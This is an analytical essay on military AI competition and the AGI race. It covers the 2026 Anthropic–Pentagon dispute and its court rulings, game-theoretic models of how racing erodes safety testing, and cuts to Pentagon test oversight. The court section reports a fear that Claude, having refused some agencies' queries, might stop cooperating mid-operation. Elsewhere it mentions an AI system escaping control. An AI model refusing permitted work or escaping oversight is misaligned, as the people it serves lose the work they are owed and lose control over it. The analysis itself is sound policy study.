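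Targeting mistakes mainly harm people near the target, as in the left-hand column. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter about the software company Palantir, cites figures from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to American forces in Somalia in the two years before the targeting project Maven arrived there in December 2017, and 153 in the two years after. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79. Commanders also loosened the targeting rules in this period and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, so the figures don't isolate any effect Maven had.

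Official names don't help tell the two contests apart. On 13 November 2026, the Pentagon renamed the office responsible for Maven the "Super Intelligence Office" but said its mission had not changed.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

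Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, didn't object to fully autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He also said that the department had turned down his offer to work together on improving the models' reliability. He used the term for weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", a narrower definition than the one in Directive 3000.09. It would probably leave out a Phalanx gun with a sailor watching it.

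Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The department has requested money for autonomous weapons, so he probably meant only weapons that use Anthropic's models. If so, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic wanted to use the models this way at the time, and they were arguing about who should decide on it later.

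On 27 February Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The government normally reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. But the armed forces kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war.

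Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance on AI safety. She wrote that "the record is slim" in describing the government's evidence (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

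On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude, Anthropic's model, refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might stop cooperating in the middle of an operation. It also held that a supplier could be a risk under this law without hostile intent, which the dissenting judge disputed.

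The ruling could affect many other suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the model after deployment. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, as almost any software company could for its own products.

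The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in late November.

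The disagreement has grown. On 20 November Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two exceptions of February. He may have meant rules that Anthropic announced on 8 October. According to NDTV, these bar customers from using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software, or to weaponise drones.

A company can hold back in one contest while racing in the other. Anthropic's refusal limits how its AI is used, which is the kind of restraint that suits an arms race, but the company kept competing to build the most capable AI. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, but it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion.

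The refusal probably did not slow the military contest much. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has cleared models from Google, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia for its classified networks. But Google's agreement reportedly excludes autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", and OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology to direct them. On paper OpenAI's limit looks at least as strict as the one Anthropic wanted, so the Pentagon may have objected less to the limit itself than to a supplier that might enforce it. An army could also build autonomous weapons even if every frontier company refused to help, since drones in Ukraine guide themselves with small, specialised programs.

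### The dangers of talking about a race

People in both contests often argue that rivals leave them no choice. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, told Dennis that it would be "beyond naive" to assume adversaries were not pushing ahead with AI as fast as possible. He was responding to engineers who had resigned from Google over its military work, and he added that safeguards would generally slow progress.

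Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, separated the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. They argued that an actual race can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and can make conflict more likely. The narrative can do harm even if the supposed rival isn't racing, because a developer that wrongly believes it is behind has the same reason to skip a test as one that really is.

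The narrative also helps people who oppose regulation. In an essay against AI safety rules, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies making the same case in newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings. One of its main examples is Alexandr Wang, though he also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues against an American Manhattan Project.

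The dangers of winning, such as an unchecked winner or a system that escapes control, apply to autonomous weapons only if someone builds something like a device that disables all other autonomous weapons. False alarms and corner-cutting can occur in either contest. After 1942, for example, the Americans feared a German atomic bomb, and their mistaken belief about how close Germany was helped to keep their own project going.

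### Whether a weapons treaty would be practice for AGI

Some campaigners want a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because it would be practice for governing AGI. They point out that both contests tempt rivals to cut precautions and involve secrecy and machines that behave unpredictably. The danger comes from malfunctions in early systems and from the effectiveness of later ones. States would have to build institutions that can handle these problems between rival armed forces. Much of the international work on AI, including the OECD's, leaves out military questions.

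The campaigners also used to argue that autonomous weapons were an easy place to start, because the public disliked them and few companies lobbied for them. That argument is much weaker now that drone makers compete for tens of billions of dollars and onboard guidance has proved useful in Ukraine. The talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Sceptics reply that AGI might well come from companies selling commercial services, so negotiating a treaty about warfare would be practice for the wrong problem. So far this looks right. They also doubt that the rules would achieve much. A requirement for human approval could be met by someone in an office clicking "confirm" on recommendations they don't understand. Diplomats have to keep treaties simple, which could leave loopholes for armies' lawyers to find. And if researchers who worry about AGI campaign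 for a bad treaty, governments may trust them less when they ask for something more important.

Campaigners answer that goodwill is not a fixed stock, and that one agreement makes the next easier. Nuclear diplomacy partly supports them. The main nuclear powers agreed to a partial test ban in 1963, a non-proliferation treaty in 1968, and both missile limits and a biological weapons ban in 1972. If the first agreement had exhausted their goodwill, the later ones would be hard to explain. But the same fear of nuclear war might have produced several of these agreements without any of them helping the next.

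The worry about goodwill therefore seems weak, but the objection that a weapons treaty would teach diplomats little is stronger. They would learn something about inspecting software, but they usually get around a veto by negotiating without the countries that object, and that would not work for AGI. The landmine ban protects people even though the United States, Russia and China did not join, whereas an agreement not to build superintelligence would be nearly useless without the United States and China, because either could build it alone. A treaty on autonomous weapons might still be worth having, but mainly for its effects on war.

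### Limits on numbers and limits at a threshold

States can restrain an arms race without ending it. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep the tonnage of their largest warships in a ratio of about 5:5:3. The treaty held for over a decade, partly because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. A navy that cheated by one ship would have gained only a small advantage, and its rivals could have responded by building another ship themselves.

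Autonomous weapons are harder to count than battleships, so limits on their use are probably more practical than limits on their number. Such limits would be imperfect, but they can still help in a contest where one violation doesn't decide the outcome.

A ratio makes no sense for a threshold. If the first superintelligence brings lasting dominance, an agreement that lets one side build five and the other three has already failed. States would have to stop before anyone built one, and far enough before it that they could catch a cheat in time. Let *m* be the time a cheat would need to get from the agreed stopping point to the threshold, *d* the time inspectors would need to notice, and *r* the time other states would need to respond effectively. The agreement is safe only if

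*m* > *d* + *r*

Suppose that *m* is 12 months, *d* is 4 and *r* is 6, which leaves two months to spare. If better algorithms cut *m* to 8 months, the agreement is no longer safe, even though everyone has kept to it. The parties would have to keep moving the stopping point back as algorithms improved, or limit computing power more tightly.

Negotiators used this reasoning in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Inspectors could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but there is no comparable measure of how close a company is to automating AI research.

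*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. One alternative it offers is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. That might help with drones and targeting software, but it would probably fail to cover work toward transformative AI, because the companies trying to automate AI research are doing so as civilian businesses.

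An agreement of this kind might also fail without anyone gaining lasting dominance, as happened after 1945. States would then be in an arms race with much more dangerous systems and have to negotiate limits on numbers and uses after all. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed limits on long-range missiles 23 years after the first Soviet atomic test.

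## How each contest changes the incentive to be safe

An army that skips testing usually ends up with a worse weapon, so it has a selfish reason to test. A developer racing to build transformative AI first may lose by stopping to test, and if it doesn't stop, a failure may hurt its rivals as much as itself. Theorists have built several models of this choice, with conflicting conclusions, mostly because their assumptions differ about who suffers from a failure and what happens to a competitor that waits. None of the models is based on data from real programmes, so the percentages below illustrate the arguments and are not forecasts.

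### A year of testing

Suppose an army has a new autonomous drone that succeeds on 60 per cent of its missions. A year of testing and repairs would raise that to 90 per cent. Multiplying the drone's years in service by its success rate gives its "effective years", a rough measure of how much use the army gets from it.

| Years until the drone is obsolete | Field it now | Test it first |
|---|---|---|
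| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

If the drone stays useful for *T* years, fielding it now gives 0.6*T* and testing it first gives 0.9(*T* − 1). The two are equal when *T* is 3. Testing first is better if the drone stays useful for longer than that (8.1 against 6 over ten years) and worse if it becomes obsolete sooner (0.9 against 1.2 over two years).

Testing is worthwhile only if the weapon will stay useful for more than three times as long as the test takes. If enemy jammers will make a drone useless within two months, a year of testing is pointless, but a week is still worthwhile. Fast-changing technology is therefore a reason to test quickly rather than skip testing.

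The prospect of war changes the calculation more. Suppose the drone matters only if a war starts, and the army has nothing to fight with if war starts during the year of testing. If the chance of war during that year is *q*, testing is worth 0.9(1 − *q*) and fielding now is worth 0.6, so testing is better as long as *q* is below one-third. An army should test if it sees a 5 per cent chance of war within the year, but field what it has if it sees a 50 per cent chance.

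The same calculation applies to a race to be first. A developer could launch a system now that has a 60 per cent chance of working, or spend a year raising that to 90 per cent and risk a rival getting there first. If the chance of losing the race in that year is above one-third, the developer does better by launching now. An arms race in which war seems close therefore creates the same pressure to cut testing short. The pressure is much weaker in a peacetime arms race, because a rival's new drones don't increase what an army loses by testing for another year unless they also make war more likely or make the army's own drones obsolete sooner.

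An army could also field the drone now and improve it during testing. Over ten years this gives 0.6 + 9 × 0.9, or 8.7 effective years, more than either of the other plans. But these figures leave out the harm a failed mission can do. If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, perhaps by killing the army's own soldiers, the untested drone is worth only 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 a year, and the tested one 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. The break-even point then falls from three years to 16 months. If a failure does one and a half times as much harm as a success does good, the untested drone is worth nothing, and the army should keep it out of service even in wartime.

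### Who suffers from a failure

This last calculation depends on how much the army cares about the people its failures hurt. A *private risk* falls mainly on the party that cut corners, while a *shared risk* falls on everyone, including rivals. The risk that a drone attacks its own side is private. The risk that it kills foreign civilians is neither private nor fully shared, and an army that gives those deaths little weight has less reason to test its drones.

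*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes races for dangerous new technologies from build-ups of existing arms. The main dangers of a build-up are war and wasted money, whereas in a technology race the work itself can cause a disaster. Developers have more control over that risk than governments have over whether war breaks out.

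A Soviet biological weapons laboratory once leaked anthrax over the city of Sverdlovsk, and the victims were Soviet citizens. The virus behind the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 also seems to have come from a laboratory, but it spread to countries that had nothing to do with the accident. Like the anthrax leak, most failures of today's autonomous weapons hurt the country responsible for them. People who fear superintelligence expect its failures to harm other countries too, as the epidemic did.

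### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work mostly builds on. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

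A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. When it is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the trailing team, because that is the chance that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The trailing team will overtake if

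*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

So the highest safety level at which the leader still wins the race is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. A lower level would add risk without any benefit.

| Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

If the leader in the middle row chose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the trailing team could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the trailing team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so it would overtake. When the leader chooses 0.4, overtaking and losing are both worth 0.2, so the trailing team has no reason to overtake.

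This partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead leaves room for safety. But the leader spends its entire lead on safety only because it knows the exact size of that lead and because the trailing team also cares about disaster. The 80 per cent figure comes from assuming that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the ratio of how bad losing would be to how bad a disaster would be, so a low figure can describe friendly rivals, or bitter ones who think a disaster would be five times as bad as losing. Convincing both teams that the danger is greater than they thought would make this race safer.

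Sharing the prize would have a similar effect. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profit from transformative AI. If the companies pledged half, and valued the good causes as much as their own profits, an enmity of 1 would in effect fall to 0.5, and the risk in the table would drop from 80 to 60 per cent. A pledge of 80 per cent would eliminate the risk. The promise may be hard to enforce, since a company that had just won lasting power over everybody else might break it.

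#### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when the teams know more. The table shows the average risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
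| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When two teams know nothing, each expects to win half the time. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra 1 per cent risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team cuts its safety.

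A team that knows its own capability takes risks with safety if it is weak, because it can win only when its rival is also weak. When both teams know both capabilities, a leader with an advantage of more than 1 can be completely safe, which happens in a quarter of two-team races. The other races are closer, so the leader has to cut precautions to stay ahead, and most of the danger comes from near ties.

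Part of this result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect who wins, and use a number *m* to set how decisive a small lead is. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, and 98 per cent of the time when *m* is 20. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is high. Otherwise public knowledge makes the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the reckless competition between teams that discover they are close.

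Research into a new idea probably depends more on luck than scaling up a known method does, so information about rivals may become more dangerous as teams get closer to building transformative AI. That isn't a good argument against inspections, because they also make agreements possible. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

### When the careless developer pays

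*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the risk falls on the developer that takes it. In its main model, a careless developer works *v* times as fast as a careful one and always beats it, but has a probability *r* of losing everything it has gained. Developers copy competitors who are doing well rather than calculating the best strategy.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any earnings along the way. The payoffs, per unit of time and in units that make the prize 1 for a careful developer that wins alone, are:

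| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careless | (1 − *r*)*v* | (1 − *r*)*v*/2 |

Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if 0.5 is greater than (1 − *r*)*v*/2, so *r* must exceed 1 − 1/*v*. But copying favours whichever strategy does better against an even mix of both. Caution therefore spreads only if 0.5 + 0 is greater than (1 − *r*)(*v* + *v*/2), which requires *r* to exceed 1 − 1/(3*v*).

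If carelessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers become careful without any regulation. Between the two thresholds, they would all be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Below 33 per cent, they do better on average by being careless, and Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules would reduce social welfare.

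However, they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to bystanders. The last conclusion is therefore a poor guide to regulating a technology that could hurt the public. The middle range is more useful. It shows that carelessness can spread even when the careless developer bears all the risk, because careful developers get nothing when they lose.

A long race is closer to an arms race with no set end. The final prize is so distant that developers care mainly about what they earn in each round, and speed matters little. They can also retaliate, for example by starting carefully and then copying the rival's last move. This strategy outcompetes constant carelessness once the risk exceeds 25 per cent, given the values in the paper's main example and nobody checking for unsafe work. At a risk of 50 per cent, carelessness therefore loses the long race to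 developers who retaliate, even though it wins the short one.

Han and colleagues also tried sharing the risk, so that a careless developer's accident wipes out its careful rival's gains too. In short races this changed almost nothing, because a careful developer that had lost the race had no gains left to wipe out. In long races it made carelessness more common. With the values above, the threshold for the retaliating strategy rises from 25 to 50 per cent, since being careful no longer protects a developer from its rival's accidents.

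### When everyone pays

In Han's model, the worst outcome is ending up with nothing, and the loser of a short race gets roughly that anyway. But a catastrophe could be much worse than losing. The finance scholar David Tan includes this possibility in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and reaches a bleak conclusion. The "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute's article described comes from his model.

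Two states can each deploy an AGI. Let *V* be its value if it works, *π* the probability that it does, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* what a disaster would cost each side. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- for the state that deploys first, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the state that waits while its rival deploys, −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when a state compares them, and the advantage of going first is *πV* − *I* however large *D* is. The next table uses invented values, with *V* = 50, *I* = 10 and an 80 per cent chance that the AGI works.

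| | Disaster costs each side 200 | Disaster costs each side 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −10 | −170 |
| Wait while the rival deploys | −40 | −200 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 30 | 30 |

Both states would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get 0. But each would rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even if the disaster were five times as bad. Tan's suicide region, which widens as the disaster gets worse, is the range of values for *V* in which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by it.

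The probability of disaster still affects the decision, even though its size doesn't. If the chance that the AGI works were 10 per cent instead of 80, the advantage of going first would be 0.1 × 50 − 10, or −5, and neither state would want to go first. States in a reckless race therefore have some reason to listen to evidence that the technology doesn't work yet, even if they ignore warnings about how bad a failure would be.

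The conclusion also depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that his model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. But a state is unlikely to be certain that its rival will deploy. If the chance that the rival deploys is *q*, and otherwise nobody does, waiting is worth −40*q* when *D* is 200, which beats −10 as long as *q* is below 25 per cent. When *D* is 1,000, waiting is worth −200*q*, which beats −170 as long as *q* is below 85 per cent. If there is any real chance that the rival will hold back, a worse disaster gives a state more reason to wait, which is the opposite of Tan's result.

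Tan's model also assumes that a disaster is equally likely whichever state deploys. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the trailing team can win only by being less safe than the leader, so overtaking makes a disaster more likely, and fear of one holds the team back. Tan considers a different case, in which each state believes that its own precautions are better. If a state thinks that its AGI has an 80 per cent chance of working and its rival's has 70 per cent, the advantage of going first rises from 30 to 50 when *D* is 200, and to 130 when *D* is 1,000. Fear of disaster then speeds up the race. Each state's belief that it is the safer one is probably the most realistic part of the model, since several AI companies have justified joining the race by saying that they are more responsible than their competitors.

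Tan suggests making some of the risk private again. A regulator could require a developer to deposit a large sum before deployment, which the developer would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to depend on the missing certificate because there might be nobody left to collect it after a global catastrophe. The liability would have to be 2*D* to make a developer as cautious as the two sides together would want, because each side loses *D*. Tan concedes that nobody could afford this if *D* were the loss from global ruin, but smaller sums would still discourage careless deployment. It is also unclear who could impose such a penalty on a superpower.

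### When restraint can prevent the disaster

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race in which the two countries can both hold back. Each chooses at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets more than the other, but acceleration makes the AGI more dangerous.

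In a simplified race between two countries, finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 4. If both move at the same pace, they are equally likely to win, but a country that accelerates alone always wins. If the winner accelerated, both countries lose an amount *C*.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 7 | 4 − *C* |
| Accelerate | 10 − *C* | 7 − *C* |

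If a country's rival accelerates (the right-hand column), the country gains 3 by accelerating too, however high the cost, because *C* cancels out just as *D* does in Tan's model. If the rival keeps to the baseline (the left-hand column), *C* matters, because the country can avoid the cost entirely by keeping to the baseline too. If *C* is 2, accelerating is better in both columns, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *C* is 7, accelerating against a cautious rival gives 3, while keeping to the baseline gives 7. Mutual caution is then stable once both countries have chosen it, but so is mutual acceleration.

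The RAND report reaches a similar main conclusion, that countries tend to race when the first-mover advantage outweighs the perceived downsides of acceleration. When the downsides are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. A follow-up, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation. Both results depend on countries recognising the downsides. In the 2025 model, countries also have identical beliefs about them, which is optimistic because one government that dismisses the danger is enough to start a race.

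Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. States in their model either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins, or pause, with no risk. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

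| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race, or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

In the top row, a catastrophe is at most 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Anyone who thinks that superintelligence could cause human extinction would presumably put *C* much higher than 8.9. On these assumptions, a state that does should pause even if its rival is racing, which Tan's model rules out. The models differ because a state that pauses in this one still has an 18 per cent chance of safely reaching superintelligence first. Pausing also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12, whereas waiting in Tan's model leaves the risk unchanged.

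That assumption is doubtful. In the model, a state that "pauses" keeps working towards superintelligence at a slower, perfectly safe pace and may win, whereas a state that observed a real moratorium would stop. Nobody knows whether a perfectly safe approach exists. If racing rivals always beat states that pause, the disaster term drops out again, and no value of *C* makes it worth pausing alone. The argument for pausing together is more robust because it depends only on each side believing that the other will pause too. Katzke and Futerman also rely on this belief when they call the contest a trust dilemma.

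A lead can also cause trouble here. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and *C* is 2, the formulas imply that the leader should pause whatever its rival does, and that the laggard should exploit this by racing. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence helps, because a state then gains less by cutting corners. Doubling this uncertainty in the model lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

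Roussel and colleagues think that states' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, AI safety summits and an executive order that Joe Biden signed in 2023. This is weak evidence about what governments believe now, since Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. These two facts are reasons to check the paper's assumptions, though they don't affect its algebra.

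### Weapons that could start a war by accident

Tan's result, which he says might plausibly apply to autonomous weapons, doesn't apply to most of them, because the prize for being first is small and many of the failures harm the army's own side. In his model, no state would rush to deploy if second place were worth as much as first.

The best candidate for an exception is a weapon that could start a war by mistake. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts inadvertent escalation among the shared risks of new security technologies. If one country's drone misread the movements of another country's patrol boat and fired on it, the mistake could draw both into a war that neither wanted, even if the second country's drones had worked perfectly.

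Even so, the risk would affect the decision, because each state can reduce it by testing its own weapons. Suppose each side's untested drones have a 2 per cent chance of starting a war in which each state would lose 100. A state can eliminate its own 2 per cent by spending 3 on testing. That saves it an expected loss of only 2, so it doesn't test. But testing would also save its rival 2, and if both tested, each would spend 3 to avoid an expected loss of about 4.

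That is a prisoner's dilemma, but it would stop being one if the war were destructive enough. If each state stood to lose more than 150 in the war, it would save more than 3 by testing its own drones, and would test them whatever its rival did.

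## Whether military competition has cut the testing of AI systems

In April 2000 a V-22 Osprey crashed in Arizona and killed all 19 Marines on board. The V-22 takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. As it came in to land too steeply, one rotor sank into its own turbulent wash and lost lift, and the aircraft rolled over. The V-22 programme had planned 103 tests of this hazard, called vortex ring state, but carried out 33. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that "schedule pressures" had led the programme to skip the rest.

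In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre quotes the V-22's programme manager as saying that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could. No rival was about to field a similar aircraft, so a funding deadline alone was enough to cut the testing by two-thirds. The cut didn't save time, because the Pentagon grounded the V-22 after another fatal crash in December 2000, and the aircraft entered service only in 2007.

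### What would count as evidence

The public record on the V-22 is unusually clear. It includes the number of tests planned, the number flown, an official explanation for the gap, and an accident caused by the hazard that the missing tests concerned. No autonomous weapon has a comparable public record. The evidence on AI is mostly staff numbers, budgets, deadlines and officials' instructions, and each of these can mislead. An office that loses staff may have had too many, and a weapon may reach troops sooner because its testers worked faster. Even a proven cut in testing is not evidence that competition caused it unless the timing, or the reasons officials gave, point to a rival.

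Scharre predicted in 2021 that competition would cause a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces skip tests to field AI before their rivals and end up with accident-prone systems. He thought that without competition, armed forces could probably manage the risks reasonably well. His argument relies on AI being harder to test than older technology. Engineers can read an ordinary program and check what it does in each case it provides for, but a neural network has no list of cases to read, so they have to try it on examples and hope that the battlefield resembles them. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, doubted that the usual methods for verifying software would work on neural networks at all.

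Armed forces also tolerate accidents that would close most businesses. More than 5,000 American servicemembers died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Even a slow bureaucracy can rush one stage of a programme. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before the first test flight, a decision that its top buyer later called "acquisition malpractice".

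Scharre's examples support his claim that armed forces sometimes skip tests, but neither the V-22 nor the F-35 shows that competition with a rival was the reason. His prediction is also hard to check against later evidence, because testing of military AI was poor to begin with. The RAND Corporation judged in 2019 that the Pentagon's methods were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Weak testing in 2026 might therefore be a continuation of the old problem, and only a decline in testing would support his prediction.

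### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon has made at least one large cut to its oversight of weapons testing. Congress created an independent test office there in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. The army, navy and air force run most of the tests, and the office checks that the tests are realistic and reports its findings to the defence secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 106 of the 126 posts were filled when he gave the order.

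Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, Military Times reported. The contractor ran the database of test results, so for about two months the remaining staff had trouble getting the data they were supposed to check. In a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Democrats in Congress said the office's budget had been cut by almost 80 per cent.

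The main evidence on what followed is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published in June. The office had recovered to 45 posts by then, but unevenly. The table uses GAO's figures for the office's main areas of work, and the last column is calculated from them. The rows for May 2025 don't include all 126 posts.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
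| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 | 90% |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 | 64% |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 | 53% |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 | 43% |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 | 26% |

The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell too, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes had finished testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, but the office also decided that some no longer needed its oversight. Each person still has more work than before the cuts. The office had about 2 programmes per authorised post before the cuts, nearly 6 just after them and nearly 4 once it had 45 posts.

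Staff told the auditors that they were overseeing more programmes, including some in fields they didn't know, and that this made weapons more likely to reach the troops with undocumented flaws. Military Times points out that the auditors identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a weapon arriving with an undetected fault. The staff's colleagues had lost their jobs, which may have influenced what they told the auditors, but they were probably also in the best position to see the risk.

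None of this was specific to AI. The office oversees bombers, ships and missiles as well as drones, and most of the programmes on its list are not autonomous weapons. But some of the losses matter more for autonomous weapons than for other weapons. The reorganisation abolished two directorates, one of which handled emerging technologies. The auditors also heard of gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that brings down many drones in Ukraine.

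Oversight of testing is also weak for fast-track programmes. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the armed services skip some of the usual steps to field a weapon sooner, and the law doesn't explicitly give the test office authority over it. Congress provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 for the office to oversee more of these programmes, and by February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. Staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. A cheap drone that its makers expect to replace within a year or two seems a likely candidate for the fast track.

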